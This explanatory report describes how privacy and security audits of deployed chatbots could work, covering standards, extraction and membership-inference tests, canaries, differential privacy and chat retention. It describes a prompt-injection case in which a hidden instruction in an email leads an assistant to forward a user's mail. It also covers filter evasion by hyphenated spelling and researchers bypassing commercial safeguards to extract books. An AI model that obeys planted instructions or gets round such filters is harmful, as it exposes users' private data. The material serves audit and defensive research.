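# Trustworthiness audits of deployed AI models: what assessing privacy and security would require

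## What is a trustworthiness audit, and against what is a model judged?

A trustworthiness audit of an AI model is a qualified person's systematic check of whether the model and the product around it deserve the trust people put in them. Most of the models concerned are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and offer them to the public as chatbots and assistants. Users tell them about symptoms, debts and quarrels at work, and many assistants can now read their users' mail and files. The training text also contains the names, addresses and phone numbers of people who may never have used a chatbot.

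Developers publish promises about how they protect all this, but outsiders have few ways to check whether they keep them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply, and that most outside reviewers have access only to public information and public products. They are also advocates of outside audits. Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes them, and several co-authors work for groups whose business is evaluating models.

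Trustworthiness covers many properties, including accuracy, fairness and safety. Privacy and security are narrower concerns about who can access information and whether anyone can turn the system against its users.

### Audit, evaluation, verification, certification

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise.

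An evaluation measures what a model or system does. For example, a tester might give a chatbot the opening words of 10,000 emails from its training data and count how often it continues with the sender's real phone number. The result is a number, but nobody has yet said which number would be acceptable. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. For example, if a developer has promised to erase deleted chats within thirty days, someone might go through the company's storage to see whether it does.

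An audit usually contains some of each. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, who then assures others that the information the company gave is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standard. The phone-number test becomes part of an audit once somebody has set a limit, say one hit in 10,000, and the auditor reports whether the chatbot stays under it. Bogen wants evaluators to set that limit before they run the test. If they choose it afterwards, they tend to pick one that suits the result.

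Certification may follow an audit. A certifying body states that an organisation or product meets a published standard, generally for a fixed term. Fixed terms suit chatbots poorly because developers keep changing the model, its instructions and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would prefer "live" certification, which lapses or goes back for review when one of its assumptions no longer holds.

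Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define "audit" more narrowly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Borrowing from accounting, they use it for checks on a system's outcomes, which mostly happen after release and are somewhat punitive. They use "assurance" for work that also covers how people built and run the system, so much of what Brundage and colleagues call auditing would count as assurance here. The distinction matters when a law or contract provides for "an audit". A check on outcomes alone could not verify the thirty-day promise, because a chatbot's output can't show whether the company's backups still hold a deleted chat.

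Checks also differ in scope. Bogen arranges them from exploratory (look for any harm) to specific (measure one harm against a defined benchmark). Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, can be either. A search for unforeseen harms needs many kinds of people who are free to choose their own approach, while a test of one safeguard may work better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol. Most of a privacy and security audit should be specific. Specific findings are good at getting companies to act, but an auditor who tests only what the developer has promised will miss leaks that those promises don't cover.

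### First, second and third parties

In a first-party review, the developer does the reviewing itself. In a second-party review, the reviewer has a business tie to the developer, as when a bank examines the company that supplies its chatbot. In a third-party review, the reviewer is independent of the developer.

The label "third-party" doesn't guarantee much independence. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, includes employees of the same company who work on other teams. Brundage and colleagues ask for much more, including freedom from commercial and political influence. Bogen avoids the label and asks who decides which systems the reviewer sees, what questions the reviewer may ask, and whether anyone else reads the answers. Most people would call a firm a third party even if the developer pays it,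 chooses the one model it tests, and must give permission before it publishes. But the developer controls each of Bogen's points in that arrangement, so the firm falls well short of what Bogen calls high independence, where no one constrains the scope of the inquiry or how the reviewer describes the findings.

A developer's staff can see everything but have reasons to judge it favorably, while outside auditors are more independent but tend to have less access, at least for now. Brundage and colleagues propose giving outsiders deep and secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor still has to take on trust.

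### The model and the system around it

Strictly speaking, a model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and the code to run them. Users interact with a deployed system, which combines the model with the developer's standing instructions, filters on inputs and outputs, a memory of earlier chats, tools such as web search or email, and the databases that store conversations. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

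Testing the model alone can mislead an auditor about the product in either direction. A tester may find that the bare model recites a real person's address, while in the product a filter catches the address before the user sees it. The product would pass that test, but a user might still get the address by asking for it with a hyphen between the letters, and a thief who copied the weights could run them without the filter. Conversely, a product can leak private data even if its model never recites any. If the developer connects the model to a user's inbox, someone can send a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant may obey it and forward the user's mail. A tester who had only the weights, without the inbox, could not have seen this happen.

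Some failures hardly involve the model. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, and no test of the model would have revealed the bug.

Readers of a published result therefore need to know whether the tester had the weights or the product, which version it was, and which tools were switched on. Developers' documents often leave this unclear. Brundage and colleagues note that "model cards" frequently discuss parts of the system, while "system cards" frequently discuss the model. Bogen asks auditors to state which version they examined.

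Brundage and colleagues would go further and audit the whole company, because they argue that risk comes from software, computing hardware and management together. This seems right for a question such as "who can read my chats?", because the answer depends on staff permissions and habits at least as much as on code. It also makes the audit bigger and the auditor more dependent on the company's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues also argue that when a hospital builds its own chatbot on a rented model, an audit of the hospital would be fully credible only if someone had also audited that model.

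### The NIST characteristics, and why nobody can fail them

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a company's own claims and compare its practice with its stated policies, regulation and industry best practice. Regulation already supplies some tests, such as the one in European data protection law for whether a model counts as anonymous. But the best-known general list of what makes AI trustworthy is voluntary. It comes from the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which a US federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released in January 2023.

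NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system is secure and resilient, privacy-enhanced, safe, valid and reliable, explainable and interpretable, accountable and transparent, and fair, meaning that someone manages its harmful biases. The rest of the framework sets out four functions for an organisation that wants its systems to have these characteristics: govern, map, measure and manage.

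These qualities are reasonable headings for an audit, but they don't work as a standard because none comes with a unit, a test or a threshold. The agency describes a secure system as one that keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. For privacy, it names values, such as anonymity and control, that should guide design. The framework doesn't specify, for example, how many phone numbers a chatbot may give away before it stops being privacy-enhanced, and the agency leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate.

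NIST left this gap deliberately, because it wrote the framework for organisations of every size and sector and for any use of AI. A single number could hardly suit both a warehouse scheduler and a chatbot that people tell their secrets. As a result, two auditors could apply the framework to the same chatbot in good faith and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The framework lacks what Brundage and colleagues call inter-rater reliability, the extent to which different auditors draw the same conclusion from the same evidence.

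NIST's later work has so far narrowed the gap only a little. In July 2024 the agency added a profile for generative AI, with suggested actions for the risks particular to it. In August 2026 it published a draft method for testing AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework (TEVV is short for test, evaluation, verification and validation). According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) announcement *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method has four stages and helps each organisation build its own evaluations instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. That suits a company choosing software for a particular job but does little to help a regulator compare two chatbots. In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, chiefly those that act as agents, and of defences against them. The taxonomy is stated to be a common language for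 future guides on assessing security, so NIST is still defining the terms that those guides will use.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which directly touches the privacy or security characteristics. NIST still relied on the original characteristics in April 2026, when it announced a profile for critical infrastructure. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The official diagram of the new framework keeps the same four functions. Version 1.0 is the only completed text until the agency finishes the draft.

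### What ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 certify

Companies that want a document to show their customers use other standards that an outsider can actually check them against, three of which are very common.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning people and procedures. A company must have a policy on AI, name who is responsible for what, assess the risks and the effects on people, decide how to treat each risk, and review its own work. Kim and colleagues class the standard with the NIST framework as guidance that organisations mainly use internally, to govern the AI they build or buy. An outside body can certify that a company meets these requirements, but the certificate does not cover how any particular model behaves.

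ISO 27001 is the older equivalent for information security. The company works out what information it holds and what threatens it. It then goes through a list of 93 controls, such as access rights, encryption and backups, and either adopts each one or explains why it doesn't apply. The company also decides what the certificate covers, so a reader has to check that it includes the chatbot.

SOC 2 is an American report, not strictly a certificate, in which a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The security criteria always apply, but the privacy and confidentiality criteria apply only if the company chooses to include them. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants test whether the controls worked over several months, for instance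 by sampling former employees and checking that someone closed their accounts on time.

A developer could hold all three and still deploy a chatbot that tells a stranger who asks where a woman lives, because the model memorised (kept closely enough to reproduce) the home address she once posted on a forum. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer could have listed memorisation as a risk, removed duplicate pages from the training data to reduce it, and had a manager accept the remaining risk. Under ISO 27001, it could have encrypted the training data and restricted who could open the files. For the SOC 2 report, accountants could have sampled a year of access records and found them in order.

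The stranger had an account and used the chat window as the company intended, so there was no break-in. Every control worked, but the address came out of the model's weights, while the accountants had been looking at the records of who opened a database. The inbox example is similar, because the assistant that forwards the mail is using permissions that its owner gave it.

A conscientious company could add a control such as "test every release for memorisation", and the certifier would then look for proof that staff ran the test, but the company would still set the pass mark. Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the expectations gap, where the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers.

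### Taking apart "this chatbot is private and secure"

There is no agreed standard for the model itself, so an auditor has to judge it against the developer's claims, which are usually too vague to check. For example, "this chatbot is private and secure" contains at least eight claims that could each be true or false independently of the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would refute it |
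|---|---|---|
| The chatbot does not give away personal data from its training text | Determined attempts at extraction, compared with the training data itself, stay under a limit fixed in advance | The chatbot produces a private person's details, and the same details turn up in the training data |
| The developer does not train on the chats of users who opted out | Records trace the opt-out setting through to the final training set; marked chats that the auditor planted in opted-out accounts are absent from it | A planted chat appears in the training set |
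| Deleted chats are gone by the promised date | A search of databases, logs and backups finds nothing from the auditor's test accounts after that date | One surviving copy, with no exception in the policy to cover it |
| Only authorised staff can read chats, and the company records each time they do | Permission lists match job roles; months of access records are complete; a trial by an unauthorised employee fails | A staff member opens a chat without authority or without leaving a trace |
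| One user cannot see another's chats | Attacks on logins, shared links, stored memory and temporary copies all fail | Text from one test account shows up in another |
| Text planted in a web page or document cannot make the chatbot send out the user's data | Skilled attackers who adapt to the defences succeed less often than a stated limit | Private data from a test account reaches the attacker |
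| Outsiders cannot steal the model's weights | A review of the storage and of everyone with access to it, plus a mock theft that fails | The mock thief leaves with a copy, or could have |
| The system that the auditor checked is the one people use | Technical evidence ties the tested version to the live service, and the developer reports changes | The live service runs different weights, instructions or filters |

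Most of the rows are claims that something never happens. A single case can refute such a claim, but clean tests can't prove it, because they only provide evidence that the failure is rarer. Developers seldom put limits in their promises, so an auditor who wants to sign a positive finding has to rewrite the claim to say that attackers with a given level of skill and amount of time succeed in fewer than a stated number of attempts.

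The certificates help with some rows much more than with others. A SOC 2 Type 2 report bears directly on staff access, and ISO 27001 is somewhat relevant to deletion and the theft of weights. A buyer would learn almost nothing from the three documents about training data or planted instructions. Good results in one row don't make up for a bad result in another, so a single grade for "privacy and security" would hide what a user needs to know. Someone who never connects an inbox can accept a weakness to planted instructions in email. Quick deletion of chats doesn't help the woman on the forum, who may never have had one. Even careful definitions can leave her out. Brundage and colleagues, for example, name customer data and the privacy of users when they explain what "information security" covers.

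Judging a company by its own claims also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer that promises deletion within thirty days can fail the third row, which it could avoid by promising nothing about deletion. If auditors only verified claims, companies would be safest making few claims and keeping them vague. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing presupposes meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. For a model that reveals someone's address, the standard would have to specify how hard the auditor should try to extract it and how many successful attempts would count as a failure.

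## How can an outsider tell whether a model gives away personal data from its training?

An outsider who can use only the chat window can sometimes catch a model giving away personal data. But most of the better tests need something only the developer has, such as the training data, the probabilities the model computes while generating an answer, or the ability to plant test records before training.

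Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. The model learns mostly general things, such as grammar or the capital of France, but it also memorises some passages. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *The Secret Sharer*. They added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the mixture. When they entered the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model completed the number. Neither excess capacity nor overfitting explains this result, because the model was too small to memorise all the news and they had stopped training before it began to overfit.

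Rare and distinctive passages in the training data are particularly at risk of leaking. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) includes phone numbers and email addresses among the data that can leak, and notes that memorisation can increase with the size of the model and of its training data.

### Extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output text it has memorised. In the usual test, a tester gives the model 50 tokens of training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words).

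Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so a single attempt understates what a persistent user could get. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) replaced the yes-or-no result with a probability over many attempts. If one attempt reproduces the passage with probability p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one reproduction is

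1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, that comes to about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 attempts.

A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate p, the chance that the model produces a whole passage, without generating any replies. p is the product of the chances of the passage's tokens, so if the model gives each of 50 tokens a 90% chance, p is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. A developer can calculate this for a million passages, but an outsider who sees only replies has to estimate p by prompting the model repeatedly.

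The 50-token test is not well suited to personal data, because personal details are short. If a chatbot correctly gives a woman's home address that it memorised from a forum, but rewords the sentence around it, the tester may record a failed extraction. The tester could score the address alone, but some of the hits may then be good guesses.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's apparent extraction is guessing. They tested OLMo 2, an open model whose training data anyone can search, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the data ended. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages right and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was attributable to guessing. With 50 tokens, the rate on training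 passages fell to 0.74%, and the only later passage that matched turned out to have been in the training data.

They propose scoring a set of control passages in the same way as the suspect ones, and claiming memorisation only for a passage that scores above nearly all the controls. The number of controls limits how low an auditor can hold the rate of false claims. With 999 controls, the limit is one in 1,000. For the woman's address, suitable controls would be the addresses of similar people that never appeared in the training data, and an auditor needs to search that data to be certain they are absent. The model may still have memorised a passage that fails the test, since another prompt might bring it out.

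Cooper and colleagues also separate what a model has memorised from what someone could realistically extract. By their test, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Extracting some of the rest would have taken longer than the age of the universe. An auditor worried about strangers using the chat interface should care mainly about the smaller figure. The larger one matters more if someone might steal the weights, because a thief can examine the model's probabilities directly and isn't limited to sampling.

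### Books from four commercial models

These experiments used open models, which have no filters around them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the United States, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They had the same black-box access as any paying customer.

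For each book, the researchers gave the model a sentence or so from the opening and asked it to continue. If the reply was close enough to the original, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book, until the model refused, the book ended or their budget ran out. Gemini and Grok complied straight away. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they first had to get past the safeguards, which for the first Harry Potter book took 258 attempts with Claude and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. To rule out coincidence, they counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly.

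| Model | Safeguards bypassed first? | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered | Longest near-exact run | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. Harry Potter was also an extreme case, and most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and failed to extract it, as expected.

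The study was about copyright, so its 95.8% figure doesn't measure how likely a chatbot is to give out an address. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Famous books are on the web in many copies, whereas an address may be there only once. The researchers could also check the output against each book, but an outsider who receives an unfamiliar phone number can't easily tell whether the model memorised it or made it up.

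What does carry over, I would say with some confidence on the evidence, is narrower.

Filters and refusals slowed determined customers but didn't reliably stop them, so an auditor can't accept a filter as proof that a model won't reveal memorised addresses. A refusal is also weak evidence. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but when Ahmed and colleagues started again from later chapters, they could extract different memorised text. Developers have released newer models since 2025, and the percentages don't apply to those, but the same method could be used to test them. The results could help determine whether a model counts as anonymous under European law.

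### Membership inference

Membership inference means trying to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. An auditor who has that data can search it directly, so in an audit the technique is mainly a way to measure leakage. If it works, the model must behave differently on records it trained on, and its weights must hold some information about them. The fact that a record was in the training data can also be sensitive in itself. If a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller, specialised set) on the records of an HIV clinic, anyone who can show that a man's record was in the set has learned that he was a patient there.

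The simplest attack measures how well the model predicts the record and guesses "member" if the prediction is unusually good. Two rates describe how well this works. The true-positive rate is the share of members the attack flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags.

Researchers pay most attention to an attack's true-positive rate when its false-positive rate is very low. Suppose 100 people on a list of 10,000 were in the clinic's data. An attack that flags 60% of members and 30% of non-members picks out 60 patients and 2,970 other people, so a blackmailer would learn very little from it. An attack that flags 5% of members and 0.01% of non-members picks out five patients and about one other person. It misses 95 patients but still breaches the privacy of the five it finds. The usual summary measure, the AUC, would hide this because it averages over all thresholds.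 It is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and a value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

Attacks on large language models have mostly performed poorly when researchers tested them properly. Many early successes came from a flawed comparison. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CheckMIABench*, a simple word-counting program caught 94.7% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate without using the model at all, just by telling old articles from new ones. The best published attack did far worse. Wang and colleagues removed the age difference by attacking a copy of each model saved partway through training. They drew members at random from the text already used in training and non-members from the text not yet used. Because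 the training text was shuffled, the two groups didn't differ in age or style. Of the six published attacks they ran on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *OLMo-Detect*, where they ran 18 attacks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. The two best attacks each averaged an AUC of 0.68. Much of that came from curated maths problems, which were far easier to detect than other text, and one of the two scored only 0.59 on ordinary pre-training data. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, scores changed by as much as 0.42, more than enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

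Those attacks may just have been weak. The strongest kind requires training many "reference" models, some with a given record and some without it, to learn how much difference the record makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It did better when a model was trained on the same data repeatedly, reaching an AUC of 0.797 after ten passes. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and nobody outside a large developer could afford to repeat the exercise on a current chatbot. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes the ordinary auditor as having one deployed model and no means of training others.

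Fine-tuned models leak more about their training data. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), an attack on a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters correctly identified 12.42% of the texts that were in the training data, while wrongly flagging 1% of those that were not. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes therefore has more reason to run this test than a developer that trains on text from across the web.

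Membership inference and extraction can also give different results. Hayes and colleagues checked the 1,000 records that their attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, and 713 were. But they couldn't realistically extract any, because even the easiest would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To accuse a developer fairly, an outsider has to know how often the attack would flag a record that the developer never used. That requires knowing how the same model would behave without the record, and the outsider can't retrain it to find out. Testing the attack on newer text is a poor substitute because newer text differs in other ways, as the Wikipedia benchmark showed. The objection partly applies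 to Cooper and colleagues, whose controls were also newer articles. But the articles they compared were much closer in date, and a change in writing style is unlikely to explain why a model readily reproduces a long passage. Zhang and colleagues accept extraction of long passages as sound evidence.

### Planted test records

They also accept a method that avoids the problem of the missing comparison. Before training, someone adds a made-up random record, called a canary, to the training data. Because the canary is random, a model can rank it above similar records only if it learned the canary in training.

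Carlini and colleagues introduced canaries together with a score called exposure. Suppose the canary is a sentence ending in a random nine-digit number. There are a billion numbers it could have ended in. After training, the tester ranks all the possible sentences by how likely the model finds them, with the likeliest at rank 1, and calculates

exposure = log2(number of possible canaries) − log2(rank of the planted one)

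If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30, the maximum for a billion candidates. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20. If it ranks in the middle, as an unseen number would on average, its exposure is 1. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker would need. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) points out that the maximum depends on the number of candidates. An auditor therefore can't compare scores across different kinds of canary.

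Exposure can detect memorisation long before anything appears in a chat. Carlini and colleagues used it on Smart Compose, a Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email and was trained on the mail of millions of people. They planted random word sequences, called canaries, in the training data between one and 10,000 times. The rarest showed no sign of memorisation, and those planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for extraction. By contrast, four copies of a canary were enough for a small translation model to memorise it completely.

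Current practice adds a control group. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) at Google Research fine-tune a model on emails mixed with 3,000 canaries and hold back another 3,000 of the same kind. They then count how many canaries from each group the model can complete, and use the difference to measure what it learned from the planted ones. They recommend planting canaries in the training run of the model the company will release, since a separate test model might memorise differently.

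Canaries, which are random strings planted in training data to test memorization, depend on the developer. They have to be inserted before training, in a known number of copies, so a regulator can't add them after release. Ranking a canary against other possible strings also requires the model's probabilities, which chat products generally don't show. Outsiders have one partial option. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article it posts and later check how a model ranks it. If the number ranks first among the billion possibilities, the odds of that happening by chance are one in a billion. A low rank would mean much less, because the publisher can't know whether the developer collected the article, removed the number or used the page at all.

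An auditor who relies on the developer to plant canaries has to guard against cheating. The developer knows which records are canaries and could block them in the chatbot's output or leave them out of the training data. Checking the final training set would reveal the omission, and ranking the canaries by the probabilities the model assigns to them would bypass the block.

### Differential privacy

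All these tests look for leaks after training. Differential privacy limits them in advance. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A training method is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

P(training on D gives a result in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a result in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0, a record has no effect, and at ε = 2, it can multiply the probability by at most about 7.4. A second number, δ (delta), is a tiny allowance for exceptions to this limit. To enforce the limit, developers usually cap how far each example can move the model's weights at each training step, then add random noise to hide the example's remaining influence.

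The guarantee holds only if the developer has implemented it correctly, and an auditor can check this with an attack. Let the outcome be "the attack says that the record was in the data". When the record was there, this happens at the true-positive rate (TPR), and when it wasn't, at the false-positive rate (FPR). The definition then requires TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, which rearranges to

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

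If an attack catches 10% of planted records at a 1% false-positive rate, and δ is close to zero, then ε is at least ln(10), or about 2.3. A developer that had promised ε = 2 would have broken its promise, since at ε = 2 no attack could catch more than about 7.4% at the same false-positive rate. The auditor estimates both rates from a limited number of trials, so *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses the cautious end of each confidence range.

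The calculation gives only a lower bound. If the auditor's attack finds nothing, the bound is zero, which may mean that the model is private or that the attack is weak. Auditors used to need many training runs to get a useful figure, which ruled out large models. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes how researchers now get a meaningful bound from a single run by planting many independent canaries in it.

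*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ around one in ten billion. Its developers tested roughly a million passages from the training data with the usual 50-token method and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model they compared it with had shown some.

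The loss in quality was large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. On easy science questions it scored 51.8% against 71.3%, though on a test of social reasoning the gap was only three points. Its developers say it performs about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap may have other causes, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe. But a large loss on trivia is to be expected, because a model that can't rely on any single passage will struggle with facts that appear in only a few.

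The guarantee also protects only a sequence of 1,024 tokens, somewhat under 800 words, rather than a person. The developers included some documents in the training data as many as seven times, and each copy counts separately. If the woman's forum post was included seven times, the combined limit would be ε = 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. That is hardly a guarantee, although the clean extraction test is some reassurance. An auditor who reads "differentially private" in a developer's documents should ask what ε is and what counts as one record.

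It also matters which stage of training the guarantee covers. A developer can fine-tune an ordinary model with a privacy guarantee, but *VaultGemma* warns that this doesn't erase anything the model had already memorised.

### Whether unlearning removes data or hides it

If someone asks a developer to delete their address, removing it from the training files doesn't change a model already trained on those files. The surest way to remove it from the model is to retrain without it, which is too expensive to do for each request. Cheaper methods, called "unlearning", adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. A developer might also just add a filter that blocks the address, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

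An outsider using only the chat window can't tell whether memorised text has been deleted from a model or only suppressed. Training a model to behave like a chatbot suppresses a good deal of this text, and further training can undo the effect. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles that came from its earlier training, not from the fine-tuning data. This wasn't a test of unlearning, but it shows that a model can retain memorised text that it doesn't reveal in chat.

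Canaries allow a fairer test. The developer trains the model on a set of canaries, the auditor records their exposure, and the developer then applies its unlearning method to half of them. If the method works, the exposure of that half should fall to the level of canaries left out of training. The auditor then fine-tunes the model on unrelated text and measures exposure again. The model can't learn a random number from unrelated text, so if the exposure of the "unlearned" canaries rises back well above that of the canaries left out of training, the data was still in the weights.

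Wang and colleagues mention membership inference as a possible way to check unlearning, but this only works if the attack could find the record before the deletion. If it couldn't, it will also fail afterwards, and the unlearning method will pass whether or not it did anything. A developer may also remove the forum post successfully while the same address survives from a page that quoted it, so the auditor should test for the address and not only for the post.

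### Harms that have no source in the training data

Every test so far compares a model with its training data, and some harms to privacy don't involve that data.

A model can infer private facts from what a user writes. Someone who mentions a tram line, a night shift and the price of a school lunch may have revealed roughly where they live and what they do, without stating either. Differential privacy in training doesn't prevent this, since the clues are in the conversation. An auditor could test for it using writing from volunteers who have disclosed such facts, and count how often the model's inferences are correct. The count needs a baseline, because if 70% of the volunteers live in one city, a model that always names that city will be right 70% of the time without inferring anything.

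A model can also make false statements about real people, such as a criminal conviction that never happened. An extraction test would record this as a pass, because the statement matches nothing in the training data. To find such errors, an auditor has to ask the model about a sample of real people, including some who aren't well known, and check the answers against reliable records. The developer can't fix an invented conviction by deleting it from the training data, because it was never there.

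## How would an auditor check what happens to users' conversations?

A developer can keep copies of a conversation in many places besides the model, so an auditor can learn little about them by testing the model. The auditor has to find the copies, work out who can read each one, and check whether that matches what the developer promised.

Even finding out what developers promise is difficult. For *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six American developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) as they stood in May 2025, along with related sub-policies and help pages. There were 28 documents in all, six of them OpenAI's. Nearly every developer disclosed practices in the smaller documents that it had left out of its main policy. The wording was also vague enough to confuse careful readers. King and colleagues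 write in their text that Google offers no clear way to opt out of training, but their summary table lists one.

Developers revise these documents often, and several did so during the study. An auditor should therefore save dated copies and judge each chat by the policy in force when it took place.

### The path of one conversation

Suppose a man pastes a letter from his bank into a chatbot and asks what to do about his missed mortgage payments. His message goes to the developer's servers, but the app may also send details of his visit to other companies, such as advertising or analytics firms. An auditor could see which ones by recording the traffic leaving his phone.

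Automatic filters then scan the message for signs of danger or abuse. If he has written that he can't go on, a filter may flag the chat, and the developer may keep it longer than his other chats. All six developers appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. To check whether his chat was kept longer, an auditor would need the log of flagged chats and their retention settings.

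The developer also stores the chat under his account, where an intruder or a curious employee might read it. Access logs would show who opened it, if they cover every route to the data. In 2025, Google kept chats for 18 months by default. Anthropic kept them for five years, or 30 days if the user had opted out of training, and Meta set no fixed limit.

Some chats go to human reviewers. Google warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Removing the man's account name from the chat would do little to hide his identity, since his name is also in the bank's letter. Contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person. An auditor should look at the transcripts exactly as reviewers receive them, and at the record of which reviewer received each one.

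Google disconnected reviewed chats from users' accounts and kept them for three years. Disconnecting the chats helps protect users' privacy, but it may also prevent Google from finding a user's chat when they ask for it to be deleted.

The chat may then go into training data. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers trained on consumers' chats by default. Anthropic had announced in August 2025 that it would stop asking permission first and let users opt out instead. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's written policies didn't mention AI training. Developers generally left business customers' chats out unless the customer opted in. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. A model trained on the man's chat could memorise his details. To find out whether his chat was used, an auditor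 needs the data's lineage, meaning records that link each chat and its opt-out setting at the time to the training sets that included it and the models trained on them.

A chatbot with long-term memory may save a separate note that a user is behind on his mortgage, and the note could survive when he deletes the chat. Microsoft and OpenAI had switched memory on by default. OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT could use memories when writing queries for outside search providers, so the note could affect a search about something else. The auditor would compare the stored notes with the log of outgoing queries.

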